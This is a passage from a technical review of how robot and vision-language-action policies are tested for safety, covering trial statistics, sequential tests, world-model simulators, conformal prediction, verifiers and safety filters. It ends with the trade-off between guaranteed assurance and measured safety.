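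All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty attempts to lift the same mug from the same spot may provide little more information than five.

### Why the count starts again

Trial results apply only to the policy tested and the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a robot never fails in daylight and fails 2% of the time in evening light. If 1% of the test trials take place in the evening, its overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, and it has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even if it does, it would fail an average of once in 100 trials in a building where half the work happens in the evening.

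Retraining has a similar effect because it changes every part of the network at once. A new version may fix ten known failures and introduce a new one. Using the old trials as evidence about the new network requires an assumption about how little its behaviour changed, which nobody can check by inspecting the parameters. An engineer who retrained every week would need another 120 hours of testing every week. Repeating the old scenarios is a useful check for lost skills, but if the engineers trained on those scenarios, a pass is weak evidence about performance in new ones.

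A verified safety filter removes the need to restart the trial count for the failures it covers, but the count still restarts for all other failures, such as spills or unfinished tasks.

### Stopping a test early

An ordinary statistical test gives more false positives when an engineer checks the results as they come in and stops early to save trials. An engineer who compares two equally good policies at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of declaring one better at some point. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem, which *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes as p-hacking.

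*Sequential tests* allow for repeated looks. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of fair bets against the claim that the robot is unsafe. Suppose the engineer wants to reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and hopes that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each trial:

$$W \leftarrow W\times\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\ \text{ after a success}, \qquad W \leftarrow W\times\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\ \text{ after a failure}.$$

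If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the stake stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So an engineer who sees it reach 20 can stop testing immediately and claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

This takes 3,327 clean trials, about 11% more than the fixed test, but the engineer can check the results after every trial and continue testing after a failure. Each failure divides the stake by ten, which takes about 2,560 more clean trials to recover.

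The reduction in trials is larger when engineers compare policies, because a big difference shows up early. The test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores that give partial credit. It used data from an earlier study that ran a fixed 50 real or 200 simulated trials per policy and task. On that data, sequential tests needed up to 50% fewer real trials and 70% fewer simulated ones.

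Ranking many policies is harder because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so the standard Bonferroni correction would test each pair at the 0.11% level instead of 5%. *AnyRank* (2026) loosens this threshold for unsettled comparisons by giving them the unused error allowance from settled ones.

### Looking for rare failures

Most random trials test easy cases. *FATE-VLA* (2026) reports that the failures of vision-language-action models are often sparse and clustered, so simple sampling may underestimate the risk. Its method learns from earlier tests which scenes are likely to cause a failure, then picks new scenes that are risky and different from those already tried. Searching for failures can greatly change the results of a test. The gameplay filter, for example, withstood random pushes far better than it withstood an adversary trained to defeat it.

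A search helps engineers find faults, but the share of its trials that fail is not the robot's failure rate in normal use, because the trials were chosen to be hard. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often those hard cases really occur. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera in 0.1% of a robot's tasks, and the robot fails in half of those tasks. In 2,000 random trials, engineers would expect two with dazzle and one failure caused by it. If they instead run 100 trials with a lamp pointed at the camera, about 50 will fail. Multiplying 50% by 0.1% gives one dazzle failure per 2,000 tasks, and 100 trials are enough to estimate this rate well.

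The result depends on the accuracy of the 0.1% figure. If low sun is actually ten times as common, its contribution is ten times as large. The method also misses failures caused by conditions that nobody thought to vary in the search.

### Running the policy in a generated world

Simulators make trials much cheaper. A physics simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object and works poorly for cloth, liquids and other materials that are hard to describe. A video world model can start from a photograph instead. The policy receives the image and outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those. A person or another model then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

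*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a large test of this idea at Google DeepMind. The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to take planned robot poses as input and generate four camera views together. They ran eight versions of a vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison, including later tests with altered scenes.

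The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. Predictions can correlate strongly with real results and still be too low. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in reality and a simulator predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 points too low. An engineer can use such a simulator to choose a policy, but not to estimate how often that policy will fail.

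The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes, then recreated the changes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that added soft toys would affect success least, followed by a coloured cloth in the background, and that an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect it most. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across these conditions. With so few conditions, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

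Searching for dangerous behaviour is perhaps the best use of such a simulator. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing a pair of scissors lying on it. The researchers then saw the same behaviour when they tested the real robot with props. This use doesn't require calibrated success rates, because a real trial can confirm what the simulator finds. The simulator is less useful when it finds nothing, because its episodes lasted only eight seconds, it simulated contact between small objects poorly, and it sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

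#### World models that expect success

Many world models overestimate how often a policy succeeds, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. They learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they tend to generate successes. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), researchers told a world model that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but it generated a clean video of the robot lifting it. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that existing world models generally overestimated success rates, especially for weaker policies. This can hide the difference between a poor policy and a good one.

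Adding recorded failures to the training data makes predicted success rates more accurate. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 12 pairs of policies and tasks. According to its fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would be predicted to succeed 26% of the time without failure data and 19% with it. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it barely reflected this improvement. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar correction, with the average error falling from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but it measured error against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

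A world model can become less optimistic without making better predictions. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on new failures made a model more pessimistic about both failing and successful actions. A model that predicts failure half the time regardless of the action is useless for evaluation, even though it isn't optimistic.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between real success rates and those predicted by a world model. But the world model received action sequences that the policies had already produced, so the policies never had to react to generated images. The result shows that the model can predict the outcome of known actions, which is easier than simulating the robot's surroundings in closed loop.

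Other studies found larger errors. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compared 600 pairs of real and generated trials, using a world model that also predicts touch. The model underestimated success by 9 percentage points on average, and by 26 points for one policy at peeling cucumbers. *ViTacWorld* concludes that its results support comparisons between policies but not exact success rates. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation with real success rates was 0.88, but each real rate came from 20 trials. Ten successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, so part of the disagreement may come from the real measurements.

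These real-world comparisons used 20 to 90 trials per policy or task, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, so they could not be used to check predictions of rare failures.

#### Long videos and automatic judges

Small errors in a generated video feed back into the policy's next action and grow. Ma and colleagues studied this with 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition, joining 20 to 30 into each episode. People scored the episodes from 0 to 3, giving at least 2 only if the generated outcome matched the real one. Generators whose videos looked convincing at first often lost track of objects or camera positions within 40 seconds.

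Standard measures of video quality can also be misleading. Background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with the human scores, because a model that generates a still picture regardless of the robot's actions has a perfectly steady background.

Human scoring is slow, so Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model as a judge. Its score exactly matched the human score for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. That is good enough to compare world models, but not to measure a very low failure rate. If a judge marks 1% of successful runs as failures, a perfect policy will appear to fail about once in 100 runs. People can recheck the reported failures, but they would have to watch the remaining videos to find failures the judge missed.

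### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

A biased simulator can still contribute to a valid claim about the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both in reality and in simulation, and use the differences to correct a larger set of simulations. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ extra simulations, their estimate of the average real score is

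$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the real score in trial $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. Suppose the simulated average is 80%. In the paired trials, the robot scored 70% in reality and 78% in simulation. The correction is then −8 points and the estimate is 72%.

The method, SureSim, then computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, without assuming that the simulator is accurate. A poor simulator produces differences that vary widely from trial to trial, which widens the interval.

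Badithela and colleagues tested it on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a photograph. They evaluated two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects, and the other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired objects or placements and hundreds of extra simulations, and the scoring included partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

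| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Further simulations would have helped little, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the correction can be estimated. The last row shows that the benefit depends on the test as well as the simulator. Without the difficult fourth position, π0's real scores varied little, and the simulator could not predict the variation that remained.

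The proof assumes that the paired and extra objects come from the same population. In the experiment, the extra objects came from a digital library that the researchers had filtered to resemble the real objects, so the assumption held only approximately.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulations with the betting approach to sequential testing, so that an engineer can also stop the real trials at any time. The paper demonstrates the method on synthetic examples.

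These methods reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate an average score, but they help much less with rare failures. Suppose simulation and reality agree in all 60 paired trials, and a million further simulations contain no failure. The 95% upper confidence limit on the real robot's failure rate is still 4.9%, because the simulator could wrongly show success in that many cases. Without further assumptions about the simulator's errors, lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 real trials, the same number as without a simulator.

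### Conformal prediction

Trial counts give a policy's overall success rate. Operating a robot also requires an estimate of how far to trust a single prediction, such as how closely the arm will pass an obstacle. *Conformal prediction* bases this estimate on the errors of earlier predictions, and several learned safety filters use it to set their thresholds.

Suppose an engineer runs the arm 19 times and records how much the predictor overestimated the smallest gap in each run. The largest overestimate is 4 cm. If a new run is of the same kind as the other 19, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it is the largest is at most 1 in 20. If the predicted smallest gap for the new run is 10 cm, the real gap will therefore be at least 6 cm with 95% probability.

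The method works with any predictor, including a black box, and with any distribution of errors. A bad predictor produces a large margin. To reach 99.9% instead of 95%, the engineer needs at least 999 calibration runs.

*Exchangeability* is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Moving the arm to a room with glass obstacles, which the camera detects poorly, would violate this assumption. Even without such a change, the 95% is an average over all runs. If one run in 25 has a glass obstacle, the predictor could be wrong in every one of those runs and still meet its target.

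It also matters which error the calibration limits. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes SAFE, a failure detector that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. Like the disagreement threshold of Seo and colleagues, SAFE is calibrated to limit false alarms but not missed failures, which matter more for safety.

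Retraining also breaks the assumption, particularly if engineers use the calibrated detector to guide it. The policy then learns to act in ways that the detector accepts, including some it should reject. The survey argues that, for the same reason, SureSim's correction would need to be recalculated after retraining.

### Verifiers that choose between actions

In robot learning, a *verifier* is often a program that scores possible actions so that the robot can execute the best-scoring one. Such a program does not verify any property of the robot.

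*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses two verifiers based on a general vision-language model that is not trained for the task. The system intervenes when the policy's newly sampled actions differ sharply from those it planned a moment earlier. One verifier receives the camera image with several of the policy's possible movements drawn on it and picks the most promising. The other suggests a simple correction, such as a nudge to the left. The system averages the two suggestions and steers the policy's denoising towards the result.

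On seven simulated tasks, EVE raised π0's average success rate from 67.1% to 72.2%. V-GPS, a verifier trained on 175,000 demonstrations, lowered it to 27.3%, so a bad verifier can reduce success by much more than a good one improves it. EVE also lowered success slightly on a few tasks in other benchmarks, and its results on a real arm come from ten trials per setting.

Temporal Verification, by Wang and colleagues, uses less computation. A small network, which adds less than 0.15% to the policy's parameters, summarises what the robot has recently seen and done. It then scores four possible action chunks by how well they continue that history. The researchers trained the network to prefer the demonstrator's chunk to chunks from other moments in the same demonstration and to chunks that the policy had produced with too few denoising steps. Success rates rose from 73.2% to 79.8% on LIBERO-Plus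 and from 72.3% to 81.3% on seven tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark.

These are useful gains, but the robot still failed in about a fifth of the runs or more. Temporal Verification's scores also cannot serve as a safety limit, because its training objective teaches only a relative ranking, which Wang and colleagues point out is all that choosing between candidates requires. If all four chunks would hit somebody's hand, the network still picks one. In a check against the demonstrations, it chose one of the two chunks closest to the expert's in over 70% of cases, compared with 50% for a random choice among four. More candidates did not reliably help. On LIBERO-Plus, success was 79.8% with four or eight candidates and 77.5% with 16.

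Serious accidents can become more frequent even as a robot's success rate rises. Suppose a verifier cuts failures from 270 to 200 in 1,000 runs. If most of the original failures were dropped sponges, injuries could go from one to two without anyone noticing in the total. Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

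### Do cheap verdicts tell less?

*No Free Checker* mainly argues that verdicts tell us less about the task as they become easier to produce, earlier and more frequent. A person who watches the whole run is slow and expensive but can judge whether the robot did what its owner wanted. A policy's own uncertainty is available at every step with almost no extra computation, but it measures how familiar the situation is to the policy, which can be confident and still wrong.

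The EVE experiments fit this pattern. RoboMonkey, a small trained verifier, took 1.0 seconds per decision and brought average success to 68.1%. EVE took 3.6 seconds and reached 70.7% with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, and took 11.6 seconds and reached 72.2% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Success rose with decision time, but the systems also differ in how they turn a verdict into an action, and with about 1,000 runs each, the gap between neighbouring results could be due to chance. A verdict that takes 11.6 seconds comes far too late to prevent a collision.

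The survey's claim still holds for whole tasks, but with a barrier filter, a verdict on a narrow property such as distance can be early and trustworthy and also take little effort. Most of that effort goes into measuring where the obstacle is. AEGIS, for example, corrects an action in less than a millisecond, before the robot moves. If its measurements and model are right, an approved action will not bring the gripper into the obstacle, which few human observers could guarantee. But passing the check is almost no evidence that the robot will complete its task, since an arm that never moves would also pass.

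Wan and colleagues add that a verifier's verdict can become less useful once engineers start training policies against it. They propose scoring each policy with a second group of verifiers not used in its training. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the independent group's by 5, only a quarter of the improvement carries over. Researchers have measured how far this kind of training can go in language models before real performance falls. The survey found no comparable measurement for learned verifiers of robot behaviour.

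## Trading task performance against assurance

Hu's example of a fallen cyclist is harder than it looks from the 99.9% figure, because the car may avoid hitting the person that often only by always stopping and waiting for them to move. A passenger would be late, and an ambulance behind the car would be stuck.

### Measuring safety and usefulness

*Task success* is the share of runs in which the robot does its job, and the *safe rate* is the share without a failure. The *safe-success rate* is the share of runs that meet both conditions. The *intervention rate* is how often the filter changes the policy's action. Needless interventions make the filter conservative.

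In these invented figures, each car meets 1,000 fallen cyclists and succeeds if it gets past within two minutes:

| | No filter | Always stops | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 960 | 999 | 999 |
| Gets past in time | 980 | 300 | 900 |
| Both | 945 | 300 | 900 |
| Filter intervenes | 0 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Intervenes needlessly | 0 | 960 | 110 |

Always stopping prevents 39 collisions but makes the car late 700 times. The selective filter is as safe as always stopping and succeeds three times as often. The unfiltered car has the best safe-success rate even though it hits 40 people, because a collision and a late arrival lower that rate equally. An engineer therefore has to report the safe rate separately.

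A planner can be safe but still fail at its task. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a conventional planner on 100 simulated U-turns, and it never collided but also never completed a turn.

A safety filter can intervene often without reducing task success. In Mootz and colleagues' ball maze, a filter that knew the exact position of every obstacle braked at least once in half of the episodes, yet the planner reached 74% of its goals, compared with 72% without a filter. In other tasks, the interruption itself can spoil the result. Hu gives the example of people and robots building something together, where a stop can leave an uneven surface or an incomplete structure.

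### Where the cost comes from

Much of the loss in task performance comes from worst-case assumptions about people. Suppose a car 4.5 m long, moving at 3 m/s, passes a person lying along the road. It is beside them for about 2.2 seconds. If the person is assumed to be able to move sideways at walking speed, 1.6 m/s, and the car is assumed not to brake, the filter requires 3.5 m of clearance. Few roads have that much room, so the car stops. If the assumed maximum speed for someone on the ground is 0.5 m/s, 1.1 m is enough.

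Recognising that the person is lying down saves a lot of time, but the guarantee then depends on that recognition being correct and on the person not getting up. Better information saves time without an assumption about the person's behaviour only where it establishes a real limit, such as the minimum time anyone needs to stand up.

Margins for perception error are easier to reduce. If a better sensor cuts the largest error from 5 cm to 1 cm, the robot can work 4 cm closer to an obstacle with the same guarantee. But the margin has to cover the largest error, not the typical one. Bolla tested FoundationPose, a program that estimates the positions of objects, and found a median error of about 1.2 mm on one suite of household tasks. On another suite, its error for task objects that had moved exceeded 46 cm one time in ten. No arm could work at a table with a margin that wide, so the engineer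 would need a way to detect those large errors.

Computing time also increases the gap the robot needs, because the robot keeps moving while the computer works. DualShield took an average of 0.78 seconds per planning step in a simulation that advanced 0.1 seconds at a time. In the corridor example, a 0.78-second delay would add 2.8 m to the gap. Faster computers shorten the delay, but more information can lengthen it, since every extra road user or possible intention gives the planner more to calculate.

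A filter also limits which instructions the robot can follow. A filter that forbids touching anything except the target will block "push the chair aside with your elbow", even if the owner means exactly that. The filter could use a language model to interpret the instruction and permit the contact, but the safety of the chair, and of anyone sitting in it, would then depend on that interpretation. Better information mostly shifts the tradeoff here instead of removing it, because somebody still has to decide which instructions may relax a safety rule.

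### Planning around the filter

Some of the lost performance arises because the task planner does not account for the safety filter. For example, the planner starts to overtake, the filter makes the car brake, and the planner tries to overtake again. *SHARP*, short for "shielding-aware robust planning" (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), has the planner predict these interventions and adjust its plan early. Shielding is another word for safety filtering.

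Suppose overtaking takes 10 seconds, but there is a 10% chance that the other driver swerves and the filter has to brake hard, which adds 40 seconds. Waiting until the driver's intention is clear takes 12 seconds in total. A planner that ignores the filter overtakes, because 10 seconds is less than 12. A shielding-aware planner includes the possible braking delay, which raises the expected time for overtaking to 14 seconds, so it waits. It would overtake if the chance of a swerve were below 5%.

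SHARP makes this comparison over many steps. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k \ell(x_k,u_k), \qquad u_k=\phi\big(x_k,\pi_k(x_k,b_k)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the planner's proposal, $\phi$ is the filter and $b_k$ is the car's belief about the other driver. The cost $\ell$ applies to $u_k$, the action after filtering, so the planner has to account for the emergency manoeuvres it would trigger.

The computer estimates the other driver's intention from recent movements, for example how likely the driver is to prefer each lane. It then builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch follows one way the driver might behave and updates the estimate as the car would. Along each branch, the computer simulates the filter and marks the points where it would intervene. It then optimises the car's actions on all branches together, weighting each branch by its probability and applying an approximation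 of the filter's constraint at the marked points. The real filter checks the first action, the car executes it, and the process repeats.

The predictions affect only efficiency. If the planner misjudges the driver, the car may lose time, but the real filter still guards against the worst case.

Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulation on overtaking and at an intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each. All the planners used the same filter and method of inferring intentions. SHARP improved planning performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that tried to avoid collisions but did not predict interventions. The recorded drivers could not react to the robot car, and SHARP also assumes that people don't react.

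Its successor, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023), drops that assumption and also lets the planner account for what it will learn from its own actions. The car can move closer to see whether the other driver makes room, but only when the information justifies the move.

The evaluation covered 50 simulated trials of overtaking and 50 of an encounter with a pedestrian at an intersection. The new planner, which has the strict guarantee, had no collisions, and its average driving cost was 1.30 for overtaking and 1.25 for the intersection. An unfiltered version tuned for safety had higher costs, at 1.61 and 1.67. The filter handles the rare cases that could lead to collisions, so the new planner does not have to be cautious all the time, as an unfiltered one does.

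That comparison changes both the filter and the planner's awareness of it. In a test with 50 recorded drivers, every planner had a filter, so the test isolates the effect of awareness. The average cost was 1.09 with awareness and 1.35 without, and planners that did not plan to learn scored between 1.81 and 1.89. The researchers say the improvement from awareness fell short of statistical significance, although its p-value of 0.024 is below the usual 5% threshold. They also ran five trials per planner with two one-tenth-scale cars. All the trials were safe, but five per planner are too few to measure a difference in efficiency reliably.

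The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of road users, and the method assumes that the car observes the others perfectly. It also needs a planner that optimises an explicit cost function, which a vision-language-action model does not do. DualShield is a little closer to using a pretrained policy, because it generates plans by diffusion. It steers the denoising away from states that are unsafe in a worst-case game, then filters the first action. But it calculates the denoising direction from equations instead of a trained network, so it contains no pretrained skill.

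In the U-turn test, DualShield completed all 100 turns without a collision, in an average of 4.7 seconds. Another planner, with a switching filter based on the same worst-case game, also had no collisions, but it completed only 80 turns and took 7.4 seconds. DualShield's collision-free result is empirical evidence of safety rather than a guarantee for all time, because its game covers only the next second and its filter may relax the constraint when no action satisfies it.

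Hu also proposes using lights, vibrations or sounds to warn people away before the robot has to stop. This would reduce the number of interventions without weakening the filter, if people notice the warnings.

### What an engineer can promise after setting each control

The blending weight λ limits how far the blended policy can depart from the reference policy. If costs range from 0 to 10 and λ is 10, a single blended decision changes the reference's odds between two actions by a factor of at most about 2.7. A larger λ tightens this limit. The limit does not guarantee safety, because the reference policy may itself be dangerous.

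The assumed bound on disturbances determines which situations a worst-case guarantee covers. In the corridor, the robot needs a gap more than twice as large if the bound covers runners as well as walkers.

The filter's threshold sets how early it intervenes. With an exact filter, a stricter threshold adds nothing to the promise, because every valid setting is already safe within the operational design domain. It helps when the robot leaves that domain without anyone noticing. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured this with a simulated racing car. Their filter limited how much of its safety margin the car could use up at each step, to 8% in the strict setting and 55% in the permissive one. They then made the track slippery without adjusting the filter. Each entry covers 60 laps:

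| | Normal grip: crashes | Normal grip: lap time | Slippery: crashes | Slippery: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With normal grip, the strict setting added one second per lap and prevented no crashes. On the slippery track, it prevented ten crashes, and the car was also faster than with the permissive setting. A stricter filter therefore does not necessarily reduce performance.

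The last row comes from a filter that becomes stricter when the sensor readings look unfamiliar to the driving policy. It did best in both conditions, partly because its confidence measure fell at sharp corners, where low grip mattered most. Confidence fell there because the policy had trained on gentle corners. The measure could not detect friction, so on a slippery patch in a familiar bend, it would probably stay high and the filter would stay permissive.

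With a learned filter, changing the threshold changes the safety guarantee. When Mootz and colleagues tightened the limit on accepted unsafe actions from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions rejected rose from 16% to 28% for the filter with its own encoder, and from 30% to 67% for the filter with the world model's encoder. At a limit of 20%, both rejected about 4%. A poor encoder therefore matters most when the engineer wants a strong guarantee. The guarantee covers only actions like those in the calibration data, which were random. The researchers have not yet extended it to actions that a planner proposes.

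### Safety and success before and after

The table gives the percentage of runs without a failure and the percentage of successful runs, first for the original policy and then with the safety method added.

| Method and test | Safe runs | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based filter, simulated racing, normal grip | 25 → 100 | 25 → 100 |
| DualShield, simulated U-turns | 90 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
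| AEGIS, simulated arm | 17 → 69 | 58 → 68 |
| Filter and avoidance training, real arm with sponge | 0 → 100 | 30 → 75 |
| Filter with its own encoder, ball maze | 52 → 93 | 72 → 72 |
| Multi-link filter, simulated arm | 34 → 73 | 63 → 61 |
| Exact-simulator filter, LIBERO-10 | 71 → 94 | 88 → 83 |
| KLGame with collision check, simulated racing | 73 → 95 | 100 → 92 |
| Filter alone, real arm with sponge | 0 → 100 | 30 → 5 |
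| Filter on the world model's encoder, ball maze | 52 → 96 | 72 → 39 |
| Language-conditioned filter, simulated arm | 24 → 54 | 100 → 40 |

Safety and task success rise together when a safety failure also ruins the task. A racing car that crashes does not finish its lap, so preventing crashes helps it finish more laps. In the sponge task, however, a collision did not stop the arm, so the filter blocked a route that would have completed the task.

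The rows for the sponge and the maze also show that success lost to a safety filter can be recovered, through better demonstrations on the sponge task and a better encoder in the maze. An engineer who sees success fall after adding a filter should therefore check the policy's training data and the filter's inputs before loosening the threshold.

Overall results can also improve when the success rate falls. With Bolla's exact simulator, the success rate on LIBERO-10 fell, but more runs were both safe and successful. On the easier LIBERO-Spatial suite, the share of safe and successful runs rose from 86.5% to 97.0%.

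The studies define failure differently, so their figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods. In the multi-link test, moving an obstacle by more than 1 mm counted as a collision, while Bolla allowed 5 mm. The filters also had different information, since Bolla's had a perfect copy of the world and AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images. A weak original policy leaves more room for improvement, as in the racing test, where the unfiltered car crashed in 45 of 60 laps. Some samples are also small. The 75% for the sponge comes from 20 trials, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. In the maze, the success rates leave out episodes in which the block cut off the goal, while the safe rates include them.

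### Robust assurance or measured safety

Hu wants robust assurances to "complement standard statistical methods", so the dispute is over whether good statistics could be enough without them.

The case for putting assurance first is strongest when harm is rare and irreversible. Suppose a car meets a fallen cyclist once in 100,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that it hits fewer than one in 1,000, a company needs 2,995 encounters without a collision, or about 300 million km of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50,000 km a year would cover that in seven months, but would need 600 years to show that the rate is below one in a million. This testing also puts the public at risk, and each software update weakens the earlier evidence. A proof about braking distance applies from the first encounter.

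Supporters of measured safety can reply that the proof also depends on measurements, such as how fast people move and how often the camera misses them. Operating data also reveal failures that nobody thought to include in the failure set. And people may die while a system waits for a proof. If human drivers hit three fallen cyclists in 1,000 and the car hits one, keeping the car off the road means two more injuries for every 1,000 encounters. This is a serious argument, but it needs a reliable figure for the car, and rare events are hard to measure.

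The trade-off depends largely on whether engineers can state the danger and its limits in advance. They can do this fairly well for a slow robot in a warehouse, where stopping distances are short and the operator controls who enters. Results from the shielding-aware planners suggest that when they can, strict assurance can reduce task performance only slightly, at least in simulation with few road users. Omitting it would then be hard to justify. Nobody can write a comparable bound for a spilled drink or a misunderstood instruction, so the main evidence for those cases is measurement.

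The cyclist falls between these cases. A company could guarantee that the car will not touch anyone moving slower than a stated speed, then record how often people on real roads exceed that speed and how long the car makes people wait. If the waits are long, the engineers would have to show that people also stay below a lower speed before they let the car pass sooner.
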